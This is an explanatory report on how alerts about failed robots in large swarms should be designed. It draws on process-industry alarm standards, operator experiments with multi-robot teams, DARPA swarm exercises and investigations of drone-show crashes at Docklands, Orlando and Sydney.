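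Grouping combines alerts that probably share a cause into one. If ten robots slow down in the same patch of mud, the supervisor needs only one message about the mud. Horvitz and colleagues' version of the rule adds up the value of all the messages and subtracts the loss from one longer interruption. If acting on each robot saves three robot-minutes and an interruption loses ten, no single robot justifies an alert. A group alert saves 30, so it is justified even if reading it loses 15. They caution that the sum overstates the value if the messages repeat the same information. The main risk is that one of the ten robots has a different problem, such as a broken motor, and the supervisor assumes it is stuck in the mud too. The alert should therefore list its members and single out any robot that doesn't recover with the rest.

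A delay removes brief alerts, but it can hide an intermittent fault for a whole mission unless the software also counts the brief flags. EEMUA's guide covers both delay timers and counters.

Temporary suppression silences an alert that has already appeared. Control rooms call this shelving when an operator does it. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, distinguishes shelving, which moves an alarm to a separate list, from filtering, which makes it unavailable. During suppression, the supervisor can miss a new fault because it resembles the old one. In the phone study, a real call for help within 30 minutes of a false alarm would not have been passed on. A supervisor should therefore silence one type of alert from one robot, not all alerts from that robot or area.

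A dead robot in open ground belongs in a log, because a log entry doesn't interrupt anyone. Nobody learns of a logged fault until they read the log, so whether logging is safe depends on how fast the loss grows between readings. Readers can also miss a pattern, such as six motor failures in robots from the same batch, unless software searches the entries for common features.

If the robots are interchangeable, the system can alert the supervisor once total losses reach a set number instead of after each loss. Suppose the task needs 80 of the 100 robots and no replacements arrive. The swarm loses its fifteenth robot after about 78 minutes on average and its twentieth after about 107. A single alert at 15 losses replaces 15 separate ones and leaves about half an hour to bring in more robots. But the total doesn't include positions, so the supervisor can't tell from it whether all 15 were lost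 in one corner of the search area. It also counts an immobile robot that holds back its neighbours as only one loss, and omits compromised robots that haven't been detected.

### What the process industry recommends

Refineries and chemical plants have had too many alarms for decades. Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the ten minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *ISC Safety Lore Issue No10*. At such rates, operators cancel alarms just to get rid of them, without necessarily recognising what they mean.

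Two documents now set the usual limits. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the 2024 edition adds material on remote sites, as PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports. ISA, the International Society of Automation, issued the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016, and it also became the basis of an international standard, IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets for one operator's console:

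| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average number of alarms | About 1 in ten minutes |
| Highest number of alarms | No more than 10 in any ten minutes |
| Time in a "flood" (more than 10 alarms in ten minutes) | Under 1% |
| Share of alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

The target average of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. More than two alarms in ten minutes counts as poor. If every flag triggers an alert, the example swarm produces 22 alerts in ten minutes, an almost permanent flood. Requiring two flags before each alert reduces this to 2.5 if errors are independent and to seven if they cluster as assumed above. Even a perfect detector would send 2.1. With one alert per failure and an MTBF of eight hours, a supervisor could oversee at most 48 robots without exceeding the target.

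Other guidance covers which events deserve an alarm. The British safety regulator, HSE, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*, set the same condition for the control room of Fermilab, an American particle accelerator laboratory. They also want messages in plain language, with a live display of the time left to act. These principles suit swarms well. A dead robot that nobody can revive, for example, would not warrant an alarm, because the supervisor could do nothing in response.

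The numerical limits are harder to apply to swarms. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that they are for process industries with central control rooms and that other industries need to adjust them. A plant in steady operation should produce few alarms, but a large swarm of unreliable robots loses robots constantly, and many of these losses need no response. The standards also limit how many alarms stay on the display for a day or more, and ISA-18.2 sets a target of fewer than five. If a swarm left its dead robots in the field and each had its own alarm, five lasting alarms would accumulate in 24 minutes.

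The ten minutes per alarm reflect how long an operator takes to bring a plant's process back under control. A supervisor might switch off a robot's signals in seconds, but a colleague may need all afternoon to retrieve a robot from a forest. Designers of a swarm should therefore measure how long each type of response takes and use those times to calculate an acceptable alert rate. Hill and colleagues require tests with real operators in simulated emergencies before an alarm system goes into use, and these tests could supply the response times.

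## Experiments with operators who receive alerts about failed robots

The queue calculation assumes that a supervisor can turn to whichever robot the software chooses without losing time. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested this assumption in a series of experiments in which volunteers searched a simulated building with six or eight robots that kept failing. Lewis, Chien and colleagues describe the first two experiments in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, where they call the assumption the attention scheduling hypothesis.

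### Six robots and a status panel

The main task was to find victims in an office-like building full of furniture. Each robot drove itself along a planned path while the operator watched small live pictures from all the cameras. When a victim appeared, the operator selected the robot whose camera showed the victim, worked out where the robot was and which way its camera pointed, and marked the victim on a map. The secondary task was to repair failed robots. The operator had to steer each one by hand to the next point on its path, where it resumed driving itself.

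In Experiment I, 30 people with no experience of controlling robots each carried out three 15-minute searches with six robots. In one search they got no alerts and had to notice from the camera pictures or the map that a robot was in trouble. In another, a status panel showed a tile for every robot. The tile was green while the robot worked normally, yellow with a short description when it had a problem, and white while the operator was steering it. In the remaining search, the panel showed failed robots one at a time, in the order they had failed, and the next alert appeared only after the operator had dealt with the current one.

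The one-at-a-time panel had a "Dead" button because a robot that nobody could repair would otherwise stay at the head of the queue and hide every later alert. When the operator pressed the button, the robot stopped reporting and left the queue permanently. This suits a robot that will never work again, but if the robot recovers or begins to obstruct others, the operator gets no further alert about it. Because operators could repair every failure in the experiments, the experiments provide little evidence of how people would use such a button in the field.

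| Total delay per search | No alerts | All alerts | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operator selected a failed robot | 1210 s | 933 s | 1120 s |
| Before the operator selected a robot with a victim in view | 1559 s | 1303 s | 1548 s |

These totals exceed the 900 seconds of a search because they add up all the robots' delays. Showing all alerts shortened both delays compared with showing none. Although no alert pointed to a victim, showing them all also helped operators get to victims sooner, presumably because they no longer had to check the cameras for failures as well. The one-at-a-time panel was not clearly better than no alerts on either measure. Operators using it also left robots unattended for longer, at 1887 seconds in total compared with 1629 without alerts. Operators who expect the software to tell them where to go may check the other robots less often.

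Despite the faster reactions, *Effects of alarms on control of robot teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011), the original paper on this experiment, found no difference in the area searched or the number of victims found. The possible gain was small, because showing all alerts saved 277 seconds of waiting, about 5% of the 5,400 seconds that six robots spend on a 15-minute search. Even if the robots had spent all of that time exploring, an experiment with 30 people could easily have missed the effect.

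Reports of one result conflict. Lewis and colleagues also measured how long operators took to mark a victim after selecting the robot, to gauge how well they understood the robot's surroundings. According to the paper's text, operators with all alerts were slowest, at 17.6 seconds compared with 14.9 without alerts. The paper's summary table instead lists them as faster than operators without alerts, as does the table in a second write-up, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues. The tables are more likely to be wrong, because only the text gives the actual times. If they are wrong, the alerts helped operators reach victims sooner but made them slightly slower to understand the robot's surroundings once there.

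### Shortest repair first

All repairs in Experiment I were equally difficult, so the order in which operators made them should not have mattered. The order did matter in Experiment II, because some repairs took longer than others. Thirty participants each carried out three searches with eight robots, which could fail in four ways: the robot got stuck on an obstacle, its camera picture froze, its position on the map froze, or it responded to commands two to three seconds late. In a pretest with ten people, stuck robots and frozen cameras took the least time to repair. Frozen map positions took the longest, because operators mostly used the map to steer a robot to its next point.

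According to queueing theory, an operator who wants to finish as many repairs as possible should do the shortest first. Suppose three robots need repairs that take 20, 60 and 100 seconds. If the operator repairs them in that order, they wait 0, 20 and 80 seconds for their repairs to begin, an average of 33. In the reverse order, the waits are 0, 100 and 160 seconds, an average of 87. With only 90 seconds left in the mission, the operator could finish two repairs in the first order but none in the second.

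The researchers compared three panels: one with all alerts, one with only the failed robot that should take the least time to repair, and one with only the robot that had failed first. If software can direct people's attention without drawbacks, operators should do best with the panel that shows the quickest repair, unless those who see all the alerts happen to choose the same order.

| Average per search | All alerts | Shortest first | Order of arrival |
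|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking its victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

A mark was false if it was more than two metres from any victim or was a second mark for the same victim. Operators made the most false marks and resolved the fewest failures with alerts in order of arrival, although the difference from shortest-first in failures resolved was only marginally significant. Operators did about equally well on both measures with shortest-first and all alerts.

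The number of victims found did not differ between the panels, but operators who saw all alerts left four more victims unmarked. Lewis and colleagues suggest that operators who have to watch the panel and choose between robots have less attention left for the cameras. But since these operators found about as many victims and missed more, their cameras must have shown more victims, probably because more robots were moving. The extra misses are then largely chances to find victims that the repairs had created, and they did not make the search worse.

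Operators reported more frustration with the all-alerts panel than with either of the other panels, though their overall workload scores did not differ. The column of yellow tiles may have frustrated them because it constantly reminded them of unfinished work.

The researchers came to different conclusions about the same experiment. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, concluded that software can effectively schedule an operator's attention, because shortest-first matched the best panel on every measure except missed victims, where it came second. Two years later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that the two experiments together failed to confirm the attention scheduling hypothesis. The later conclusion fits the data better. Theory had predicted that scheduling would beat letting operators choose, but it only did no harm, and only if the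 software used a good order. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, adds that operators who saw all the alerts did not follow the shortest-first order, so they performed about as well as operators given that order despite using a worse one.

### Why the better order gained so little

Operators must therefore have lost about as much time from having the software choose as they saved from the better order. Lewis and colleagues considered several possible causes. People may switch between tasks less efficiently when they don't choose the moment or the next task themselves. The operators may also have had their own plans and resisted the software's. A panel with a single alert also doesn't show the state of the other robots, so operators have to reassess the situation at each switch.

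Their second write-up tested the more specific explanation that a person who chooses freely might move to a nearby robot that shares landmarks with the last one, while the software sends the operator back and forth across the building. The researchers measured the straight-line distance between each selected robot and the previous one. In Experiment I, the average was practically the same with all alerts (23.1) as with one alert at a time (22.7). In Experiment II, it was 42.6 with all alerts, 43.0 with shortest-first and 45.4 with order of arrival, and these differences were not statistically significant either.

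The test is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. The averages cover every switch, even those made to look for victims, so they could hide a difference in the switches that an alert prompted. Straight-line distance is also a rough measure in a building with many rooms, because two robots on either side of a wall may share no landmarks. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the cause remains unknown.

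A better order may also have made little difference because few robots were waiting at once. In Experiment I, the delays before operators selected failed robots add up to between 1.0 and 1.3 times the length of the search, so on average only about one robot was waiting. If the queue in Experiment II was similarly short, the software often had just one robot to offer. Scheduling should help more when several robots are waiting, but these experiments don't show that the benefit would then outweigh the disadvantage of taking the choice away from operators.

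Shortest-first also assumes that all failed robots matter equally. When they do, it gives the same order as ranking alerts by the loss avoided per minute of work. In a swarm, an operator might need five minutes to move a robot that blocks a corridor, and a shortest-first queue would put that robot behind every frozen camera that takes less time to fix.

### When the software misses failures

In the first two experiments, the alerts were always right and the software reported every failure. In *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) kept the alerts accurate, but the software reported only 90% or 50% of failures, and operators had to find the rest themselves. Operators saw either all current alerts or only the alert for the failure that was quickest to repair.

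*Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) analysed this experiment in more detail. Each of the 48 participants supervised six robots for 15 minutes, with 12 participants for each combination of panel and reliability. Every robot's path had four failures and ten visible victims. The participants knew that the software would miss some failures.

Operators resolved more failures when the software reported 90% of them. The improvement appeared mainly with the panel that showed all alerts. Operators using the shortest-first panel resolved similar numbers at both levels of reliability. That panel showed at most one alert at a time, so extra reports may only have lengthened its hidden queue.

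The robots' cameras also passed more victims when the software was more reliable, and when operators could see all the alerts. But operators with the more reliable software marked a smaller share of those victims. They also reported a higher workload, which the 2012 paper attributes to the more frequent alerts. So even correct alerts distracted operators from the main task.

When the software missed half the failures, operators tended to select robots from the camera pictures more often, which suggests that they partly made up for its misses. They could do this with six pictures on the screen, but a supervisor of a large swarm could not, especially as people are poor at noticing degradation without help.

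The 2012 paper also reports that the two panels performed equally well overall, and cites this as confirmation that software can direct an operator's attention. The experiment had 12 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference. It also tested only missed failures. None of these experiments included alerts about healthy robots, so they can't show how operators would react to the stream of false alerts that a swarm's detectors might produce.

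### Advice and orders

Software can recommend which robot to attend to and leave the decision to the operator. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) compared this approach with two alternatives. Twelve people each supervised eight simulated robots that had eight minutes to collect tokens from a building. A robot needed help to choose a destination, change its route or pick up a token. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

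The researchers had built a simulation of the mission from earlier operators' data and searched for the best order of priorities in each minute. The simulation predicted that following this order would raise the score by nearly three points. In manual mode, participants chose robots themselves. In guided mode, the screen highlighted the recommended robots, but participants could select any robot. In automatic mode, they pressed "Next" and got the robot the software had picked, although they could switch off individual recommendations.

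The scores did not differ significantly between the three modes. In automatic mode, participants spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than in manual mode, partly because they first had to work out what the robot was doing. When the researchers put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions matched the actual results. The 1.6-second difference is consistent with Lewis and colleagues' suspicion that a forced choice slows operators at every switch.

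A computer upgrade had also made the simulation inaccurate. The mouse wheel became more sensitive, which cut the time for one of the tasks from 20 to 15 seconds, so the original predictions were too low. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models will sooner or later fail in practice, and that software should guide operators without dictating to them.

Eight of the 12 participants liked the guided mode best, and eight liked the automatic mode least. Several said the highlights helped them notice robots they would otherwise have missed. Participants did not follow the advice blindly. In guided mode, their choices matched it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in manual mode, where they couldn't see it, and 30% for random choices.

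This is a reasonable case for guidance, but it rests on people's preferences and the risk that the model is wrong, since no mode scored better than the others. Participants rated their workload lower with the automatic mode, though many found it frustrating that they couldn't choose a robot. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people found the panel with free choice more frustrating. Guidance could reduce both kinds of frustration if the display highlighted one or two robots and hid the rest of the backlog until the operator asked for it.

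In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey studied when an operator should leave a robot. Twenty-four two-person teams searched for victims with 24 simulated robots. In one condition, a beep and a message suggested moving on after an operator had spent 30 seconds with the same robot. In another, the software also switched the operator to a different robot five seconds later. In the third, operators got no prompt.

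Neither the suggestion nor the forced switch changed how many victims the teams found or missed, or how many errors they made. When each person had 12 robots of their own, operators took an average of 88 seconds to mark a victim after it came into view with the suggestion, 103 seconds without a prompt and 129 seconds with the forced switch. Times varied so much between people that the suggestion's 15-second advantage over no prompt could be chance, but its 41-second advantage over the forced switch is less likely to be. Gao and colleagues think that the forced switch interrupted people's work and that they needed time to regain their bearings. However, the software picked the next robot at random, so a forced switch to a robot in urgent need might not do as badly.

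In half of the teams, the two people shared all 24 robots, so one could start work on a robot while the other was busy. In these teams, the prompts made no significant difference to the time before a victim was marked. These teams found about as many victims as the others but reported a lower workload, and the busier member of each team was less heavily loaded. For a swarm with several supervisors, this favours one shared list of alerts over separate lists, provided that the display shows who is dealing with which robot.

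### Swarms that shrink and grow

Robots that fail or return from repair also change the number a supervisor has to watch. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each rating with ratings given for the same number of drones when that number had not changed from the previous clip.

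After a small increase of two or four drones, people tended to rate their workload the same as in this comparison or lower. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as though some strain from the larger swarm remained. These effects disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, but it fell after large increases and improved after large decreases.

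Hunt and colleagues suggest that supervisors can ease into a larger swarm, while a large change resets their workload. A simpler possibility is that people partly base each rating on the one they gave a few seconds earlier. Ratings would then stay high after a slightly larger swarm and low after a slightly smaller one, even if no strain carried over. People would be more likely to reconsider their rating after an obvious change in swarm size. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on ratings, so it is the better reason to bring replacement robots into a swarm in small batches.

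The researchers used vanishing drones to measure how well people keep track of many robots. They caution that the disappearances are not meant to model real failures, which software could often report automatically. The results therefore concern the strain of watching a changing swarm. A supervisor who relies on alerts might notice the loss of two robots only as a lower number on a counter.

### What draws an operator's gaze

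An alert is most useful for a robot that the operator would otherwise overlook. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), a tool that records where operators look and helps them explain why, gives a first indication of which robots those are. In its evaluation, 12 people watched recorded video of two robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway, while an eye tracker recorded each time their gaze moved from one robot to the other.

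The researchers scored each activity by dividing its share of people's gaze shifts to a robot by its share of the time. If a robot spends 10% of its time gripping objects and gripping draws 20% of the gaze shifts, gripping scores 2. Fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, so they drew more attention than their duration would suggest. Driving and standing idle scored below 1. One participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck and regaining interest when it seemed to discover a new object.

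Without alerts, a supervisor could overlook a stuck robot that stands still, because people look at idle robots least. The evidence for this is weak, because the participants were novices who talked aloud to the robots as they watched, and most idle robots in the videos had probably not failed. Zhou and colleagues also say that a study of two robots on recorded video cannot establish how people watch a larger fleet, and they leave work with alerts to future studies.

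### From eight robots to several hundred

The robots in the alert experiments failed far more often than real ones, which makes the small number of robots less of a problem than it seems. In Experiment II, operators with all alerts resolved 17.8 failures in 15 minutes, or 71 an hour. With an MTBF of eight hours, a swarm of about 570 robots would produce that many. The rate equals about 12 failures every ten minutes, which the process industry would class as an alarm flood, and the operators were also searching for victims. So a person can handle the true failures of several hundred robots for a quarter of an hour, as long as each repair takes less than a minute and needs no visit to the robot.

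False alerts would change this. At the error rate assumed in the alert calculation, an operator would get nearly ten false alerts for every real one. An operator who keeps checking yellow tiles and finding healthy robots may well stop looking at the panel.

The displays would not scale either, because eight camera pictures and eight tiles fit on one screen but 570 do not. Sycara describes software that reduces the number of pictures by ranking still images according to how much new ground each one shows. The first ten images covered 70% of the ground that six robots had filmed in 15 minutes, and 100 images covered 99%. Operators who worked from such a queue made fewer errors and found as many victims. This would free attention for alerts, but supervisors would lose the live pictures, where they can notice failures that the software has missed.

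Which alerts are worth sending depends most on whether the swarm has spare robots. In the experiments by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, each robot had its own path with its own victims, so every failure was worth repairing. In a swarm with spare robots, the best response to many failures is to do nothing. None of these studies measured whether operators do better when the software hides such failures from them. An experiment could test this by simulating a few hundred robots with mostly harmless failures, then showing one group of operators every failure and another group only those that affect the task. It would also need a realistic rate of false alerts and sessions of several hours.

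The findings about choice should carry over best to larger swarms, because they concern the operator more than the robots. An operator who turns to one robot has to find out where it is and what it was doing, whether the swarm has eight robots or 800. For an unfamiliar robot among 800, this may take longer than the 1.6 seconds that Crandall and colleagues measured. An alert could shorten that time by showing the robot's position, recent path and suspected fault together.

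Independent robots do worse the longer an operator neglects them, so the experiments rightly counted every second of delay as a loss. Sycara and colleagues found, however, that a swarm can do better if the operator waits before giving it a command, an effect they call neglect benevolence. In one of their examples, the swarm split when the operator sent it to a new goal immediately, and only four robots arrived. When the operator waited, all of them arrived. A supervisor who responds to an alert by immediately redirecting the whole group may therefore lose more robots than the one that failed.

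## Field exercises, drone shows and accidents

The alert experiments used simulations with at most 24 robots. In military exercises and commercial drone shows, one person or a small crew has supervised a hundred or more machines outdoors, with strong wind and unplanned failures such as lost radio links and flat batteries.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The American defence research agency DARPA tested swarms in mock towns in its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of one team's two commanders during the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

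The swarm combined small wheeled robots with several types of drone. It searched the town for coded tags that stood for clues, bombs and enemies. The commander could not see the robots directly and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander mostly ordered whole tasks, such as surveying the outside of a building, and the software chose suitable robots nearby. A prepared plan could launch dozens of robots at once.

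Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots, but in the shifts they recorded, a commander working alone exceeded 100 active robots only when simulated ones were included. On 16 November, for example, the commander used 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and 103 different robots once 30 simulated ones joined. Simulated robots carry out orders automatically and never block one another, so they probably add less work than physical ones. The last shift had 140 physical robots, but two commanders shared them.

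### Who dealt with robots in trouble

The software and the field crew handled most problems without the commander. A drone's battery lasted 10 to 20 minutes. When it ran low, another drone could take over the task automatically, and people in the launch area changed the battery. Simulated enemies could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to abandon its task. A neutralised drone flew back by itself. A neutralised ground robot drove to a "medic", a tag that could revive it, or back to the launch area if the swarm had not yet found a medic. Once enough drones had landed to make it safe, a team member walked among them with a Bluetooth device to revive them.

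Robots often blocked one another when many launched together. A blocked robot first looked for a new route. If it stayed blocked, the commander could recall it, give it a new destination or "nudge" it, which made a drone climb a set distance before it planned again.

The commander pointed a hand controller at a robot to check its battery, current task and radio contact. Neutralised robots looked different on the map, and a sound and a message announced each loss. A voice reported failed tasks, and a panel always in view showed how many robots of each type were available. Adams and colleagues do not describe a ranked list of robots in trouble, so the commander apparently had to find the blocked ones on the map.

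Commanders usually gave robots time to clear a blockage themselves. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander stepped in sooner and was overloaded at times within the first five minutes. An alert for a blocked robot should therefore wait until the robot has had a fair chance to free itself. The study reports how many robots were blocked each minute but not how long they typically took to get free, which a designer would need to know to set the delay.

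### What overloaded the commander

To estimate workload, the researchers recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Neural networks trained for an earlier study, in which people supervised a simulated aircraft, converted these measurements into mental, physical, speech and hearing load. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from the earlier study for visual load. They also filled in speech load this way when recordings were missing. The overall score was

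workload = 100 × (measured load + assumed load) / 70.4,

where 70.4 is the highest load in the earlier study's model. The researchers calculated a score every five seconds and counted 60 or more as overload.

Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour in 17 hours. But a third of the overload scores came from one shift, on 16 November, and more than half of that shift's overload fell in the 35 minutes when visitors were watching.

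The highest score of the exercise, 70.2, came while the commander was trying to find out which robots were still blocked, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The longest overload of that shift lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was working out how many robots were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. Software could have shown much of this in a running count of robots by status: working, blocked, neutralised, or waiting for a battery.

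The scores partly reflect stress, which raises heart rate and breathing even when a person hardly moves. During that long overload, the estimate for physical load was about 63, far more than the commander's movements could explain. The scores also rely on an assumed visual load, which is a weakness because the job was largely visual. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, so a newcomer might have found the same shifts much harder.

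Both commanders said that choosing individual robots by hand increased their workload. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose. An alert that makes the supervisor deal with one robot increases workload in a similar way, which is a reason to let software or the field crew handle routine faults.

### Drones that fell for the same reason

On 17 November, gusts reached 45 km/h, the strongest the team had flown in. The radio network had been failing for much of the shift. Soon after a launch at 13:31, drones of one older model, the 3DR Solo, began to fall. The commander's display was not receiving the robots' data at the time. When the data returned, the commander tried to recall every Solo.

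The team's main explanation is that the wind tilted the Solos beyond their configured limit and they stopped correcting their position, although a wrong sensor setting or a hardware fault is also possible. If the wind was responsible, this was a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several units fail. Reliability models that assume independent failures omit such events. In a cascade, by contrast, one unit's failure causes the next, as when a falling drone hits another.

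Recalling all the Solos made sense because the ones still flying had the same weakness as those that had fallen. Adams and colleagues do not report that any other model fell, so the mixture of models may have limited the losses. Drone shows usually lack this protection because they fly hundreds of identical machines.

### What the crew saw at Docklands

Each show drone follows its own programmed path, so show drones are not a swarm in Şahin's sense. Those in the following accident also had no sensors to avoid one another. Anchoring therefore cannot occur, but the pilot still has to supervise hundreds of machines through one display.

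On 14 July 2023, a crew launched 500 drones over Melbourne's Docklands and lost 427 of them in the harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had a recording of the pilot's screen, and ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) reconstructs what the crew could see. The control program, made by the drones' manufacturer, Damoda, gave each drone with an error its own box, which showed its number, the error and its flight mode. The boxes had three colours:

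| Colour | Error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Autopilot failure or waypoint problem | The pilot recalls the drone |
| Orange | Low battery, or outside the permitted area | The drone returns by itself; its motors stop if it stays outside the area |
| Blue | Out of position | The pilot watches, and recalls the drone only if the distance keeps growing |

A drone with several errors appeared under the most urgent colour. This is a sensible ranking for single faults, and it resembles the priorities that the process industry recommends. The flight went as follows:

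| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the launch, with a ten-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones show errors |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot notices more than 50 position errors |
| 18:31:11 | The drones start to move towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders them to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order gets through; the first autopilot failure appears |
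| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The cause was wind, which reached 18.5 metres per second as the drones moved into the show area, above their limit of 8. Their motors were too weak to hold position, so most of the drones descended into the water while still executing the pilot's last command. Others collided on the way.

The program calculated the wind speed from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, and displayed it in the top right corner of the screen. The reading passed the limit within seconds of take-off, but no sound or warning drew attention to it. Neither pilot knew the readout existed, because it had come with a software update for which they had received no formal training.

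As many as 397 drones were out of position at once. The display marked them with blue boxes, its least urgent category, and gave no alert for the wind that had displaced them. A blue box is enough for one drone out of position, but hundreds should have triggered an urgent warning. The ATSB describes pop-up warnings for orders or uploads that failed on several drones, but none for position errors across the fleet.

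An alert might not have saved the drones. The crew had about half a minute between the first errors and the move towards the show area, and recalling the whole fleet would probably have caused collisions. The pilot said they would likely have ended the show if they had noticed the reading. ATSB did not count the missing alert as a cause, because it could not determine whether an alert would have made the crew notice and understand the reading, but it still recommended that Damoda add one. ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) also stresses effective checklists. The operator has since started using single-drone test flights to measure the wind and requiring the crew to decide at fixed points before launch whether to continue.

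The investigators also considered whether an attacker had taken over the drones. The positions on the screen matched security-camera footage, which ruled out false satellite signals. The pilot or the drones' own rules could explain every change of flight mode. Software could check mode changes during a flight and alert the pilot to any without a known reason.

### Green lights before a collision

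The display showed hundreds of errors at Docklands, but almost none in Orlando, Florida, before another 500-drone show went wrong on 21 December 2024. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the American accident investigator, about five drones did not accept their launch data at first. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, got all 500 drones onto the network about five minutes before the show, and restarted the fleet. All but two drones then showed green, and the crew removed those two.

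The crew had used the display to find two individual faulty drones, and the show could run without them. But the file with the final flight paths had never been sent to the fleet, and the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, enough to shift a drone 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The first visible sign was that the layers of drones rose unevenly at take-off. Drones then collided as they moved to their first positions, and one flew into the audience and seriously injured a child.

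Comparing the drones with one another might not have revealed the rotation, because it affected all of them alike. The software would have had to check the fleet against an outside reference, such as the approved flight plan or a surveyed point on the ground. A green light should mean that a drone has the right file and position, as well as working hardware.

After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish the show, judging this safer for the audience than pausing and recovering them, which would have taken several steps. They landed without further incident, and letting them continue may have been the pilot's best response to the many failed drones.

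### Eighty-nine drones in Sydney

Another mass failure occurred at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026) reports that of about 1,000 drones in flight, 83 fell into the harbour and six came down on land or structures nearby. Nobody was hurt.

The operator, Skymagic, told LBC (2026) that drones had begun emergency landings because of "compromised positional accuracy". It blamed outside interference, and Stevens (2026), in *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour*, reports that the company named a change in radio frequency as the cause. Interference could have this effect if the drones, like those at Docklands, relied on position corrections sent over a radio network from a receiver on the ground. The Docklands drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and needed these corrections to know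 their positions to within centimetres.

However, this explanation comes from the operator, not from an investigator. ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year. The ATSB lists the accident under both collisions and data-link problems, which fits the operator's account but is not a finding. Nelson (2026), in *Earth-Bound*, calls the event a cascading failure. Some drones may have knocked others down, but Skymagic's account of emergency landings points to a common cause.

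If interference was the cause, extra drones would not have helped, because they would have used the same radio signals. A fleet twice as large in the same airspace might have lost twice as many. A count of working drones would also have greatly understated the damage. About 91% of the drones survived, and losing the rest would be minor for a swarm searching a field, but the organisers cancelled all the remaining shows of the 22 planned over the festival's 11 nights.

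Separate alerts would also have been of little use. Even at ten seconds each, a pilot would need about 15 minutes to read and dismiss 89 alerts, longer than the 12-minute show. And each alert would direct the pilot to a single drone, when the problem was in the signals the drones shared.

### Using the number of failures as a warning

A burst of failures is evidence of a common cause, even when the cause is unknown. Suppose five of 1,000 drones normally fail during a 12-minute show, independently and at random times. On average, 0.07 drones then fail in any ten seconds. The chance that three or more fail in the same ten seconds is about 1 in 19,000, so this would happen by chance about once in 260 shows. Three failures within ten seconds therefore justify an immediate alert about the whole fleet.

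Besides grouping alerts, this raises their priority as more drones are affected. Two failures would be a poor trigger, since one collision can bring down two drones. The alert should also list what the failed drones have in common, such as their location, model, software version or radio channel. If they are all on one side of the harbour, the pilot might keep the others away from that side.

Plans for automatic emergency landings must also account for how many drones may land at once. Landing immediately is reasonable for one drone that can no longer determine its position, but when 89 land together, nobody can choose a safe place for each. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that autonomous aircraft must find safe landing places themselves, accounting for people, vehicles and buildings below.

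Until they can, safety depends on keeping people out of the area where drones may fall. At Docklands, the distance to a public jetty was 47 to 54 metres, although the operator's rules required at least 70. The ATSB calculated that the wind the drones met called for more than 100 metres.

### The shows that went well

Investigators rarely examine flights on which nothing went wrong, so accident reports do not show how often pilots safely ignore the same alerts. The Docklands pilot had flown more than 30 shows and training flights without an incident, but the ATSB does not report how many blue boxes appeared on them. If 45 position errors are common during a breezy launch, an alarm set at that number would interrupt many shows that would have gone well.

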